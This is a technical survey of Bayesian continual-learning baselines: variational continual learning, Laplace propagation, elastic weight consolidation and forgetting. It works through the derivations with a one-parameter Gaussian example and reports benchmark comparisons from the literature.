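# Bayesian Continual and Online Learning Baselines: Variational Continual Learning, Laplace Propagation and Bayesian Forgetting on Changing Data

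## How Bayesian updating carries knowledge from one batch to the next

Sequential Bayesian learning trains a statistical model on data that arrive in batches. A probability distribution over the model's parameters represents what the data so far support, and each new batch updates that distribution. The learner can then discard the data, because it uses the distribution in their place. This is useful when a data set is too large to revisit, or when privacy rules forbid keeping it.

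Researchers usually compare a new online learner with older methods, called baselines. Three Bayesian baselines come up most often, and all three start from the same short derivation from probability theory. Variational continual learning (VCL) and Laplace propagation (LP) differ in how they approximate the distribution they pass from one step to the next. Bayesian forgetting (BF) weakens the old distribution before each update, so that recent data count for more.

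### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Write θ for the parameters of a model; in a neural network, θ is the full list of weights. The prior p(θ) expresses how plausible each setting of θ is before any data arrive. The likelihood p(D | θ) is the probability that the model assigns to the data D under a given setting, so it scores settings by how well they account for the data. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the result so that it sums to one:

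p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) · p(θ) / p(D)

The left-hand side is the posterior, the plausibility of each setting of θ given the data. Since p(D) does not involve θ, people often drop it and write "∝", meaning "equal up to a constant factor". To predict, the learner averages the model's output over all settings, weighting each by its posterior probability.

Now let the data come in batches D_1, D_2 and so on, where a batch can be anything from a single example to a whole task. After the first batch the learner holds p(θ | D_1). Applying Bayes' rule again when the second arrives gives

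p(θ | D_1, D_2) ∝ p(D_2 | θ, D_1) · p(θ | D_1)

The awkward term is the first one, which still contains the old data. It simplifies if the batches are independent once θ is known, so that D_1 carries no further information about D_2. Then p(D_2 | θ, D_1) is just p(D_2 | θ), and the same step works at every t:

p(θ | D_1, …, D_t) ∝ p(θ | D_1, …, D_{t−1}) · p(D_t | θ)

The new posterior is proportional to the old posterior times the likelihood of the new data. In this scheme, called posterior propagation, the posterior from one batch becomes the prior for the next. *On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning* (Kessler, Cobb and colleagues, 2023) states the independence condition this update requires. *Streaming Variational Bayes* (Broderick, Boyd and colleagues, 2013) makes the stronger assumption that every data point is an independent draw from one distribution with one parameter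 setting.

The θ in the recursion has no time index, so the recursion assumes that one θ applies to every batch. If the process that generates the data changes between batches, the formula cannot represent that change.

### A running example with one unknown number

In a simple example, a single unknown number θ has the prior N(0,1), a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Each observation y_t equals θ plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. Kessler and colleagues work through the same model with general variances.

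It helps to track precision, the inverse of variance, which measures how firmly the data and the prior together hold a parameter in place. Let the current belief have mean m and precision P. The logarithm of its density is −½P(θ − m)² plus a constant, and the new observation contributes −½(y − θ)². Adding the two gives another quadratic in θ, which means another Gaussian. Collecting the θ² terms gives the new precision, and collecting the θ terms gives the new mean:

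P_t = P_{t−1} + 1

m_t = (P_{t−1} · m_{t−1} + y_t) / P_t

(For noise of variance σ², the 1 becomes 1/σ² and y_t becomes y_t/σ².) Suppose the first three observations are 1, 2 and 0.

| Step | Observation | Mean before | Mean after | Precision after | Variance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 4 | 1/4 |

At step 1 the prior and the observation have equal precision, so the mean is 0.5, halfway between 0 and 1. At step 2 the old belief has precision 2 and the observation has precision 1, so the mean is (2 × 0.5 + 2)/3 = 1. At step 3 the old belief has precision 3, so the mean is (3 × 1 + 0)/4 = 0.75. The prior has the same effect as one extra observation of zero.

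The mean update can also be written as m_t = m_{t−1} + (y_t − m_{t−1})/(t + 1). The first observation moves the mean half of the way to the observed value, the second moves it a third of the way, and the third a quarter. These shrinking steps are right for a constant θ, but they make the mean too slow to follow θ once it changes.

### Any order, or all at once

Unrolling the recursion back to the start gives

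p(θ | D_1, …, D_t) ∝ p(θ) · p(D_1 | θ) · p(D_2 | θ) ⋯ p(D_t | θ)

This is a product, so the order of the factors doesn't matter. Bayes' rule gives exactly the same result when a learner trains on all the batches together. In the running example, the order 0, 2, 1 moves the mean to 0, then 2/3, then the same final value of 0.75. Pooling the batches also gives (1 + 2 + 0)/4 = 0.75.

The result carries over to linear regression with Gaussian noise. Duran-Martin (2025) shows in *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* that a single pass of recursive updates, which discards each data point after using it, gives the same coefficients as ridge regression on the whole data set. Ridge regression is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients, and here the penalty weight equals the noise variance divided by the prior variance.

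Broderick and colleagues use the same product to spread the work over several machines. Each machine starts from the original prior and computes a posterior for its own batch, so multiplying the posteriors directly would count the prior once per machine. With three machines and one observation each, every posterior has a precision of 2, of which 1 comes from the prior. Subtracting the prior's share from each leaves 1 + 1 + 1 from the data, and adding the prior back once gives 4, as in the table. The products of precision and mean (1, 2 and 0) add up in the same way to 3, so the mean is 3/4.

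This exactness is the main reason for taking a Bayesian approach to continual learning. A neural network that trains on a new task by ordinary gradient descent tends to overwrite the weights that served earlier tasks, a failure known as catastrophic forgetting. In *Variational Continual Learning* (2017), Nguyen, Li and colleagues argue that the old posterior guards against this by constraining the parameters that strongly influence predictions and leaving the rest free to change. But because the posterior doesn't depend on the order of the batches, it gives the oldest batch as much weight as the newest, which is a drawback when the data change over time.

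### Why neural networks need a projection

The running example was easy to compute because a Gaussian prior times a Gaussian likelihood whose mean is linear in θ gives a Gaussian posterior. Statisticians call such a prior and likelihood conjugate. However long the stream, the posterior is fully described by two numbers, its mean and variance.

Conjugacy fails for neural networks because a network's output is a non-linear function of its weights. The product of a Gaussian prior and the likelihood is then no longer Gaussian, and in general it isn't any other standard distribution. Even logistic regression, a linear classifier followed by a squashing function, loses conjugacy. The exact posterior is still defined by the long product above, but evaluating that product requires all the old data, and normalizing it requires an integral over all the weights at once, so the learner has no compact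 posterior to carry to the next batch.

The usual remedy is to replace the awkward product, after every batch, with the closest member of a simple family of distributions. Nguyen and colleagues write this replacement as a projection. Starting from q_0(θ) = p(θ), the approximate posterior after batch t is

q_t(θ) = proj( q_{t−1}(θ) · p(D_t | θ) )

The simple family is very often the mean-field Gaussian, which treats the weights as independent. A network with a million weights then needs a million means and a million variances. A Gaussian that also recorded how the weights vary together would also need about 500 billion covariances. But the mean-field Gaussian can't represent correlations between weights. If the data determine only the sum of two weights, for example, the true posterior is a long thin ridge along which one weight rises as the other falls, and no mean-field Gaussian has that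 shape.

"Closest" needs a measure of distance between distributions, and the most common is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(q ‖ p) = the average of log( q(θ)/p(θ) ) when θ follows q

The KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Its value depends on the order in which they are compared. In the running example, the divergence from the posterior after one observation, N(0.5, 0.5), to the prior, N(0, 1), is about 0.22, while in the other direction it is about 0.40. The direction a method uses therefore affects its answer.

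Nguyen and colleagues list four projections, each of which gives a known online method. Laplace's approximation finds the peak of the product and centres a Gaussian there, with a precision equal to the curvature at the peak. Repeating this for each batch gives Laplace propagation. KL minimisation uses the member of the family with the smallest divergence from the product. Broderick and colleagues call the repeated version streaming variational Bayes, and VCL applies it to neural networks. Nguyen and colleagues chose KL minimisation because it typically beat the other projections on complex models, but that evidence comes from data that do not change.

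Moment matching picks the Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the product. Applied online, it is called assumed density filtering. *Online Inference for Dynamic Categorical Regression* (2026) recounts that this method was developed separately in statistics, artificial intelligence and control engineering. Broderick and colleagues avoided it for their topic models (models that sort documents by theme) because computing the moments for these models can take a lot of computation.

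The last kind is sampling. Sequential Monte Carlo keeps a collection of parameter settings and reweights them as data arrive, but Kessler and colleagues found that it did not scale even to the small networks they studied. They turned to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slower and more accurate sampler. It produces only samples, and the next update needs a density for its prior, so they had to fit a mixture of Gaussians to the samples, which is itself a projection.

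In the running example, the product is already Gaussian, so the first three projections return it unchanged. This lets us study the effect of exact updating by itself. In a neural network, the projection nearly always changes the product, and the changed distribution becomes the next prior. VCL performs exact inference only if the true posterior belongs to the chosen family at every step. Otherwise, the guarantees about order and pooling no longer hold.

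### Two goals, and the ways data change

The criterion for success depends on the learner's purpose. Retention is the goal of staying accurate on all earlier tasks. *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning* (Adel, 2025) defines backward transfer, a standard measure of retention, as the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks from when the learner finished each one to the end of the stream. If accuracy on one task falls from 95% to 60%, that task enters the average as −35 percentage points.

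The goal of tracking is to predict the current or next batch well while the data change. Its natural measure is one-step-ahead error, the error on each new batch before the model learns from it. In the running example, the predictions are 0, 0.5 and 1, and the errors are 1, 1.5 and −1.

How much the two goals conflict depends on the kind of change. Covariate shift is a change in the inputs alone. *CaDrift* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car detector that was trained only on sunny days and is then used in rain and snow. The weather changes the pictures but not what counts as a car. Concept shift is a change in how outputs depend on inputs. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) describes how this can happen when the threshold for a positive case moves. If doctors lower the blood-pressure reading that counts as high, a patient with the same reading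 as last year may get a different label.

Papers define these terms differently. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) uses "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution of inputs and outputs, while *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) calls any change in the input distribution covariate drift and has a separate name for cases where only that distribution changes.

How the distribution changes over time also matters. A changepoint is a time at which the distribution changes abruptly, such as when a major news story sends prices to a new level. Duran-Martin, Sánchez-Betancourt and colleagues (2024), in *A unifying framework for generalised Bayesian online learning in non-stationary environments*, contrast abrupt changes with gradual ones, such as a slowly rising mean temperature. Some changes also reverse, as the seasons do, and old knowledge then becomes useful again.

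Covariate shift need not violate the recursion's assumption. A predictive model's likelihood describes outputs given inputs, so one θ can remain correct as the input distribution changes, and a learner can in principle retain old knowledge while adapting to new inputs. This requires a sufficiently flexible model. If a straight line is fitted to a curve, for example, the best fit depends on where the inputs fall. Concept shift is more serious. When the correct output for the same input changes over time and nothing in the input indicates the time, no single θ describes all the data. The model is then misspecified, and a θ chosen as a compromise across all past data may fit current data poorly.

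In *To Retain or to Adapt?*, Lanzillota, Samiei and colleagues (2026) challenge the usual emphasis on retention. They argue that aiming for good average performance on all past tasks amounts to assuming that future tasks will resemble past ones. They compare a learner that trains on everything so far with one that starts afresh on each task. Old knowledge gives the first learner a head start, but if it also biases the solution, it does more harm than good beyond a certain task length. They still accept joint training on all tasks as the right standard where memory matters for its own sake.

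A method can do well on the next examples in a stream and fail on the stream as a whole. In *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning*, Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) built OverAdapt, a classifier that deliberately retrains only its last layer and only on the latest examples. On a stream of landmark photographs, it reached 82% accuracy on the next examples and 5% on held-out examples from the whole stream. On a stream of Flickr photographs, where the task is to guess the location, the figures were 27% and 1%.

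However, the gap overstates the conflict. Neighbouring photographs in these streams often share a label, and on the landmark stream a rule that ignores the images and repeats the last label scores 50%. When Hammoud and colleagues tested instead on examples slightly further ahead, past the run of repeated labels, the methods that retained the most also adapted best. Some of the apparent tracking had come from the order in which the photographs arrived.

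## Variational continual learning: projection by KL divergence

VCL uses KL minimisation as its projection. Nguyen and colleagues define the new approximate posterior q_t as the member q of the chosen family that minimises

KL( q(θ) ‖ q_{t−1}(θ) · p(D_t | θ) / Z_t )

Z_t is the constant that makes the product integrate to one. It is intractable for a neural network, but the minimisation doesn't need it. Write E_q for an average over settings of θ drawn from q. Expanding the logarithm turns the divergence into

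KL( q ‖ q_{t−1} ) − E_q[ log p(D_t | θ) ] + log Z_t

The last term is the same for every q, so it has no effect on which q is best. Dropping it and flipping the sign gives the VCL objective, which the learner maximises:

L_t(q) = E_q[ log p(D_t | θ) ] − KL( q ‖ q_{t−1} )

The first term, the expected log-likelihood, is high when parameter values drawn from q explain the new batch well. The second term penalizes moving away from the previous posterior. The old data affect the objective only through q_{t−1}.

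In the running example, the first observation is y = 1. For a Gaussian q with mean m and variance v, the objective is then −½[(1 − m)² + v] − ½[v + m² − 1 − log v] plus a constant. Setting its derivatives with respect to m and v to zero gives m = 0.5 and v = 0.5, which matches the exact update.

When the family is too simple for the true posterior, the result depends on the direction of the divergence. The divergence is an average over q, so it penalizes q heavily for putting probability where the target has almost none, but only lightly for missing part of the target. VCL therefore tends to return a distribution that is too narrow. For example, if two weights have N(0,1) priors and we observe their sum once with noise variance 1, the exact posterior variance of each weight is 2/3, but the best mean-field Gaussian gives each a variance of 1/2. Nguyen and colleagues give the general rule for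 linear regression, which is that the mean-field Gaussian keeps the exact mean and the diagonal of the exact precision matrix. Laplace's approximation with independent weights gives the same Gaussian, so VCL and LP coincide in this model, though they usually differ in a neural network.

### What it costs to move one weight

With a mean-field Gaussian the KL charge is a sum over weights. For a weight whose mean and standard deviation go from μ_old and σ_old to μ_new and σ_new, the charge is

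log( σ_new⁻¹ · σ_old ) + [ σ_new² + (μ_new − μ_old)² ] / (2σ_old²) − ½

If the variance stays the same, the KL penalty for a weight reduces to (μ_new − μ_old)² / (2σ_old²). Suppose training moves a weight by 0.1. If its old standard deviation was 0.1, the penalty is 0.01/0.02 = 0.5 nats, where a nat is the unit of log-probability under natural logarithms. If the old standard deviation was 1, the penalty is 0.01/2 = 0.005 nats. VCL protects old knowledge by penalizing the same move a hundred times more for the weight that earlier data had determined more precisely.

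The KL penalty is applied once per batch, while the log-likelihood is summed over all the examples in it. With 10,000 new examples, an average gain of 0.00005 nats per example is enough to offset a penalty of 0.5 nats, whereas a single example would have to supply the full 0.5. VCL therefore holds its old weights less firmly when batches are larger.

The KL term also penalizes changes in variance, adding 0.32 nats when a standard deviation halves and 0.81 when it doubles. At the optimum, the new precision equals the old precision plus the curvature of the negative log-likelihood, averaged over q. This update corresponds to the rule P_t = P_{t−1} + 1 in the running example. Where the average curvature is positive, each batch increases the precision of the weights, which makes them harder to move.

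### Training, and what the learner keeps

The KL term has the closed form above, but the expected log-likelihood of a neural network has no closed form, so it is estimated by sampling. Each weight is expressed as θ = μ + σε, where ε is drawn from N(0,1). For a fixed draw of ε, the log-likelihood is an ordinary function of μ and σ, and backpropagation gives its gradient. Blundell and co-authors introduced this training method in 2015 as Bayes by Backprop.

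Nguyen and colleagues use a refinement called local reparameterisation. The input to a hidden unit is a weighted sum of the incoming values x_i. Because the weights are independent Gaussians, this input is also Gaussian, with mean Σ x_i μ_i and variance Σ x_i² σ_i². The learner can therefore sample the input directly and separately for each example, instead of sampling all the weights that feed into it. This reduces gradient noise and speeds up convergence.

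The full procedure is short:

1. Set q_0 to the prior, usually N(0,1) for every weight.
2. When batch t arrives, freeze q_{t−1} and create a trainable copy of the means and standard deviations.
3. Maximise L_t by gradient ascent, normally with many passes over the batch. If each gradient step uses only part of the batch, scale the log-likelihood up to the full batch size, or the KL term will count too heavily.
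4. Save the result as q_t, and discard both q_{t−1} and the data.

The learner predicts by averaging the network's outputs over several weight settings drawn from q_t. Between batches it stores only the means and standard deviations. The network in the first experiment below has 89,610 weights and biases, so the learner stores 179,220 numbers, however many tasks it has seen. The original method can also keep a coreset of past examples, and it gives tasks with different labels separate heads, but neither is part of the recursion.

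The objective has no forgetting factor and no tunable weight on the KL term. Nguyen and colleagues consider this an advantage because tuning on a validation set is awkward when data arrive in a stream.

### Forerunners, most of which had forgetting

Online variational inference was nearly two decades old when VCL appeared. *On-line Model Selection Based on the Variational Bayes* (Sato, 2000) derived an online algorithm for models with hidden variables, such as mixtures of Gaussians, and proved that it converges. Sato also found that discounting past data was crucial for fast convergence. Ghahramani and Attias presented online variational learning at a workshop the same year.

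Honkela and Valpola (2003), in *On-line Variational Bayesian Learning*, built on Ghahramani's version and added forgetting. They warned against using each mean-field posterior directly as the next prior. They argued that the approximation is valid only near the current solution, so learning would get stuck at the first decent solution it found. They tested forgetting on a signal-separation problem with four hidden sources and ten mixed signals. Without forgetting, the estimates soon stopped improving. With forgetting and an effective memory of 500 samples, they kept improving until they matched a batch algorithm trained on 500 samples. They call the experiment very preliminary, but the result is striking because forgetting helped even though the data came from a fixed process. It did so by clearing out early approximation errors.

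Broderick and colleagues returned to plain posterior propagation. Their recursion works with any approximation method and, unlike the stochastic variational inference then in wide use, doesn't require the size of the data set in advance. VCL combines this recursion with the Monte Carlo training of Bayes by Backprop and applies it to sequences of distinct tasks. VCL omits the discounting that Sato had found necessary, as had Honkela and Valpola.

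### The original results

Nguyen and colleagues measured retention as the average test accuracy over all tasks at the end of the sequence. Two of their benchmarks use MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. In Permuted MNIST, every task is to recognise all ten digits, but each task scrambles the pixels in its own fixed way. In Split MNIST, the learner gets five two-way problems in turn (0 or 1, 2 or 3, and so on). Split notMNIST does the same with pairs of letters in many typefaces.

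The rivals were LP with independent weights and two methods that penalise changes to important weights. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) measures importance by the sensitivity of the predictions to each weight, and synaptic intelligence (SI) measures it from the course of training. These are the results without coresets:

| Benchmark | Network | VCL | EWC | SI | LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST, 10 tasks | 2 hidden layers of 100, one head | 90% | 84% | 86% | 82% |
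| Split MNIST, 5 tasks | 2 hidden layers of 256, multi-head | 97.0% | 63.1% | 98.9% | 61.2% |
| Split notMNIST, 5 tasks | 4 hidden layers of 150, multi-head | 92.0% | 71% | 94% | 63% |

VCL clearly beat its rivals on Permuted MNIST and came a close second to SI on the other two benchmarks. On Permuted MNIST, Nguyen and colleagues tried five penalty strengths for each rival and reported the best, an advantage VCL did not have. However, they trained VCL for 100 passes over each task's data and the rivals for 20, and it is unclear whether more passes would have helped the rivals.

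The EWC score of 63.1% on Split MNIST is suspiciously low. Guessing gets 50% on these tasks, so EWC had retained very little. But *Generalized Variational Continual Learning* (Loo, Swaroop and Turner, 2020) reports 94.0% for Online EWC, a closely related method, on a longer and harder sequence of ten such tasks. Although the networks and settings differ, the 31-point gap suggests that the original comparison underestimated EWC. A new comparison should rerun the competing methods rather than reuse these numbers.

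### Longer training and pruned units

The VCL scores were also too low. In *Improving and Understanding Variational Continual Learning*, Swaroop, Nguyen and colleagues (2019) raised them without changing the objective, mainly by training for much longer. They used 600 passes per task on Split MNIST, up from 120, and 800 on Permuted MNIST, up from 100. They report that progress can appear to have stalled when it is only very slow. They also restarted every task from small random means (around 0.1) and small variances (around 0.001), whereas the original had begun its first task with variances of a millionth.

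Accuracy rose from 97.0% to 98.5% on Split MNIST and from 90% to 93% on Permuted MNIST. The same network reaches 97% when trained on all the permuted tasks together, so the longer training closed nearly half of the gap. Swaroop and colleagues list local reparameterisation as a further improvement, but the original paper already describes using it, so the gains probably came from the training time and the starting values. Anyone who runs VCL as a baseline for only a few passes per task is testing it before the optimisation has finished.

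In the networks trained on Split MNIST, only about one of the 200 hidden units was used per task. The rest had incoming weights at or near the prior and outgoing weights close to zero, and removing them left the predictions unchanged. The objective favours this because a unit in the first hidden layer has hundreds of incoming weights and only a few outgoing ones. If the outgoing weights shrink to zero, the incoming weights can return to the prior, where they add nothing to the KL term. This lowers the KL term by more than holding the few outgoing weights near zero raises it.

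Swaroop and colleagues see this pruning mostly as a benefit because it leaves spare units for later tasks, but Loo and colleagues call it pathological. In their account, the noisy incoming weights of an unused unit would disturb the output, so training pushes the unit's bias (its constant input) far enough below zero to switch it off. The bias ends up with a low variance, so moving it incurs a large KL penalty, and the unit stays off for all later tasks. Large parts of the network can be lost after the first task.

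Both accounts may be right, depending on how hard the tasks are. Binary digit classification needs very little capacity, so the damage would hardly show on Split MNIST. On harder problems, Loo and colleagues gave each task its own scale and shift for every unit, exempt from the KL penalty, so that a task could switch off a unit without disabling it for the others. Averaged over five benchmarks, this improved the variational methods by more than ten points and Online EWC by 2.2. The larger gain for the variational methods fits their diagnosis, although the remedy requires task identity to be given.

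### A weight on the KL term

Generalized VCL, the method of Loo and colleagues, multiplies the KL term by a number β:

E_q[ log p(D_t | θ) ] − β · KL( q ‖ q_{t−1} )

At β = 1 this is ordinary VCL. At smaller values, the precision update becomes new precision = old precision + (average curvature)/β. As β shrinks, q becomes narrower, and the average curvature approaches the curvature at the mean. The β in front of the KL term cancels the 1/β in the precision, so the penalty for moving the mean stays finite. It becomes a quadratic penalty whose strength is the sum of the curvatures from all past tasks. This gives the objective of Online EWC and other methods based on Laplace's approximation. Changing β therefore moves between VCL, which averages curvature over a broad region of weight settings, and online Laplace methods, which use the curvature at a single point.

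Loo and colleagues used values of β between 0.05 and 0.2, and added a second setting that strengthens the influence of past tasks. They compared final average accuracy on five benchmarks. The two CHASY sets contain handwritten mathematical symbols, with 16 training examples per class. Split CIFAR uses small photographs, and Mixed Vision is a sequence of eight image data sets.

| Benchmark | VCL | Generalized VCL | Online EWC |
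|---|---|---|---|
| Easy-CHASY | 78.4% | 88.9% | 73.4% |
| Hard-CHASY | 45.8% | 64.4% | 56.4% |
| Split MNIST, 10 tasks | 92.4% | 94.6% | 94.0% |
| Split CIFAR | 44.2% | 70.6% | 77.1% |
| Mixed Vision | 26.9% | 49.0% | 62.8% |

Plain VCL beats Online EWC only on Easy-CHASY and trails it by more than 30 points on the two largest benchmarks. The ranking that Nguyen and colleagues found on small digit problems therefore doesn't hold here. Generalized VCL also trails Online EWC on those two benchmarks, although in theory it should at least match it, since it includes Online EWC as a limiting case. Loo and colleagues attribute this to the optimisation, which gets harder as β approaches zero.

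β is not a forgetting factor, though the two are easy to confuse. *The Bayesian Reflex* (2026) credits the original VCL paper with an update that raises the old posterior to a power λ, and then implements it by multiplying the KL term by λ. The original paper contains neither update, and the two are not equivalent. In the running example, after the first observation and with the factor set to 0.5, both updates give a mean of 2/3. But raising the prior to the power 0.5 gives a precision of 1.5, below the exact value of 2, while halving the KL term gives 3.

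The difference grows as the stream gets longer. Under the weighted KL term, the mean after t observations is their sum divided by t + β, so the first observation counts as much as the last. Only the influence of the original prior shrinks. With the power of 0.5, the first of three observations counts a quarter as much as the third. A smaller β therefore does little to help a learner follow a change. A paper that reports "VCL with forgetting" should state which formula it used.

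### Natural gradients

A learner that receives examples one at a time and must respond at once cannot make hundreds of passes over each batch. Natural gradients can make each step more effective. An ordinary gradient step treats a change of 0.1 in a mean as equally large for every weight, whereas a natural gradient measures a step by how much it changes the distribution. For the mean of a Gaussian weight, this means multiplying the ordinary gradient by σ², so for the same gradient, a weight with standard deviation 0.1 moves a hundred times less than one with standard deviation 1. The same ratio appears in the KL penalty. Sato had already proved that variational Bayes for models with hidden variables is a natural-gradient method.

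Chen, Diethe and Lawrence (2019), in *Facilitating Bayesian Continual Learning by Natural Gradients and Stein Gradients*, used this rule in VCL together with Adam, a standard optimiser that rescales each step. Over five runs, accuracy improved on Permuted MNIST. They found no significant difference on the split versions of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (clothing images), and could not explain why.

*Bayesian Online Natural Gradient (BONG)* (Jones, Chang and Murphy, 2024) went further and removed both the inner loop and the KL term. For each new observation, BONG starts from the previous posterior and takes one natural-gradient step of fixed size on the expected log-likelihood. At that starting point q equals q_{t−1}, so the KL term has zero gradient and can be left out of a single step. The old posterior still limits the update because it sets the starting point and the scale of the step.

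In the running example, the learner starts with mean 0 and precision 1 and observes 1. The curvature of the log-likelihood adds 1 to the precision, making it 2. The gradient at the old mean is 1 − 0 = 1, and multiplying it by the new variance of 1/2 moves the mean to 0.5. This single step gives the exact answer, and Jones and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the model is conjugate.

For networks the step is only approximate, so BONG was tested on the first 2,000 MNIST images, using a convolutional network with 57,722 parameters. Each method was scored by the log-probability it gave to held-out labels as training went on. BONG did better than a version that took several natural-gradient steps on the full objective, including the KL term, and better than a single ordinary gradient step. Bayes by Backprop, the closest of the four to the way VCL trains, generally did poorly. The best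 version of BONG replaced sampling with a linear approximation of the network. Storing a few directions of correlation between weights alongside the individual variances also helped.

When VCL is used as an online baseline, a poor score may come from the optimiser rather than the KL projection. Running a one-step natural-gradient version alongside the standard one would help to separate the two. However, Jones and colleagues used training and test images from the same fixed distribution and left changing data to future work.

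### Variants from 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly keeps the recursion and changes one of its parts. *Sequential Function-Space Variational Inference via Gaussian Mixture Approximation* (2025) replaces VCL's single Gaussian with a mixture and uses distributions over the network's outputs instead of its weights. *Adaptive Variance-Penalized Continual Learning with Fisher Regularization* (2025) adds an asymmetric penalty on the variances, on the grounds that reweighting the KL term has not kept the posteriors accurate. Temporal-difference VCL uses several past posteriors at once.

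*Bayesian continual learning and forgetting in neural networks* (2025) keeps the mean-field Gaussian and the KL projection, but changes the target to the posterior given only the most recent batches, D_{t−N} to D_t. Because it excludes older data by design, this variant departs furthest from the assumption that one θ fits the whole stream.

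## Laplace propagation: projection by local curvature

Laplace's approximation sets the precision of its Gaussian to the curvature at the peak, measured by the second derivative of the negative log-density. With multiple weights, the second derivatives form a matrix called the Hessian. Two algorithms that pass such Gaussians along are called Laplace propagation. The original revisits old data until its approximation converges, whereas the baseline in continual-learning papers uses each batch once and discards it.

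### The original algorithm

In 2003, Smola, Vishwanathan and Eskin, in *Laplace Propagation*, set out to find the peak of a posterior when the data set is too large to optimise in one go. They write the posterior as a product of factors: the prior t_0(θ), and a likelihood t_i(θ) for each block of data. Each factor gets a Gaussian stand-in. The prior is usually Gaussian already, and the other stand-ins start as constants. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

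1. Pick a block i and multiply its true factor t_i by the stand-ins for all the other factors.
2. Find the θ that maximises this product.
3. Expand log t_i to second order around that θ, and make the result the new stand-in for block i.
4. Move to another block, and stop when all the blocks give the same θ.

The expansion in step 3 keeps both the slope and the curvature of log t_i because a single factor rarely peaks at the same point as the whole product.

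Smola and colleagues prove that θ* is a fixed point of this procedure if and only if it is a local optimum of the full posterior. If the procedure has converged to θ*, Step 2 found a maximum there, so the slope of log t_i and the slopes of the other stand-ins add up to zero. Step 3 gave every stand-in the same slope and curvature at θ* as its true factor. Replacing the stand-ins with the true factors therefore changes neither the total slope nor the total curvature, so θ* is a local optimum of the full posterior. Conversely, at a local optimum the true slopes add up to zero, so the slopes of stand-ins built there do too, and no further update moves θ.

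The lemma doesn't guarantee that the procedure converges or that it finds the global maximum. When Smola and colleagues trained Gaussian-process classifiers on blocks of roughly 500 examples, it converged in fewer than three iterations when it updated the blocks in turn, and in fewer than six when it updated them in parallel. If every factor is Gaussian, one iteration is enough. But revisiting a block requires its data, which a learner on a stream has usually discarded.

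### One pass over each batch

Nguyen and colleagues use "LP" for a learner that goes through the batches once. In *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ritter, Botev and Barber (2018) call this scheme the online Laplace approximation and keep "Laplace propagation" for the version with repeated updates. Their label is clearer, but the baseline is still usually called LP.

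Suppose the learner holds a Gaussian with mean m_{t−1} and precision P_{t−1}. When batch t arrives, the negative logarithm of the old Gaussian times the new likelihood is, up to a constant,

J_t(θ) = −log p(D_t | θ) + ½ (θ − m_{t−1})ᵀ P_{t−1} (θ − m_{t−1})

The new mean m_t is the θ that minimises J_t. For the new precision we differentiate J_t twice. The second term is quadratic, so it contributes P_{t−1} at every θ, and the first contributes the Hessian H_t of the new loss:

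P_t = P_{t−1} + H_t(m_t)

In the running example, the curvature of each observation's loss is 1 everywhere, so the update is exact. For a neural network, the procedure is ordinary training with a quadratic penalty, followed by one extra pass over the batch to measure the curvature. Unlike VCL, Laplace propagation doesn't sample weights during training.

The learner measures H_t once, at m_t, and never corrects it, even though later batches may move the weights to places where the old loss has quite different curvature.

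### What the single pass loses

A classifier with one weight illustrates the problem. Every input is 1, so the model assigns a positive label the probability σ(θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The prior is N(0,1). The first batch has 20 positive labels and the second has 20 negative labels. If the learner trains on both batches together, the labels cancel out and the posterior peaks at 0. Each label contributes a curvature of σ(θ)(1 − σ(θ)), which is 1/4 at 0, and the prior contributes 1, so the precision there is 1 + 40/4 = 11.

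After the first batch, the single-pass learner minimises 20 log(1 + e^(−θ)) + ½θ². Setting the slope to zero gives θ = 20/(1 + e^θ), so θ ≈ 2.13. The model then gives a positive label a probability of 0.894. The curvature of the loss is 20 × 0.894 × 0.106 ≈ 1.90, and adding the prior's precision of 1 gives a total precision of 2.90.

For the second batch it minimises 20 log(1 + e^θ) + ½ · 2.90 · (θ − 2.13)². The minimum is at about −0.49, and the precision rises to 7.61. A learner that follows the original algorithm would now go back to the positive labels:

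| Update | Mean | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Positive labels | 2.13 | 2.90 |
| Negative labels (the single pass ends here) | −0.49 | 7.61 |
| Positive labels again | 0.01 | 10.71 |
| Negative labels again | 0.00 | 11.00 |

The single pass ends below zero because the loss on the positive labels flattens out once the model fits them well. Its curvature is 1.90 at 2.13, but 5 at zero. Under the stored quadratic, moving from 2.13 back to 0 raises the loss by 6.6 nats, while the true increase is 9.3. The negative labels therefore move the estimate too far, and after equal numbers of each label, the learner gives a positive one a probability of 0.38. If the negative labels come first, the pass ends at +0.49, so the result depends on the order, as it would not with an exact update.

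### Elastic weight consolidation

The most widely used relative of LP is elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, derived from the same approximation. After training on task A, with final weights θ*_A, the learner trains on task B by minimising

L_B(θ) + (α/2) · Σ_i F_i (θ_i − θ*_{A,i})²

Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to springs that tie each weight to its old value, with stiffer springs for the weights that matter more. The stiffness F_i is a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix. It equals the squared gradient of the log-probability of a label with respect to weight i, averaged over the inputs and over labels drawn from the model's predictions. Near a minimum, the Fisher matrix matches the second derivative of the loss, but computing it requires only first derivatives,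 and its diagonal entries are never negative. The penalty weight α is tuned. Most papers write it as λ, although it is unrelated to a forgetting factor.

EWC relies on the spare capacity of large networks. Many weight settings perform equally well, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues expect to find a good solution for task B near the one for task A. On Permuted MNIST, a penalty of equal strength on every weight preserved performance on task A fairly well but left little room to learn task B, whereas EWC learned both. They also trained an agent on ten Atari games in sequence, where human-level play on all ten would score 10. The agent learned several games with EWC, but its total score stayed below 1 without it.

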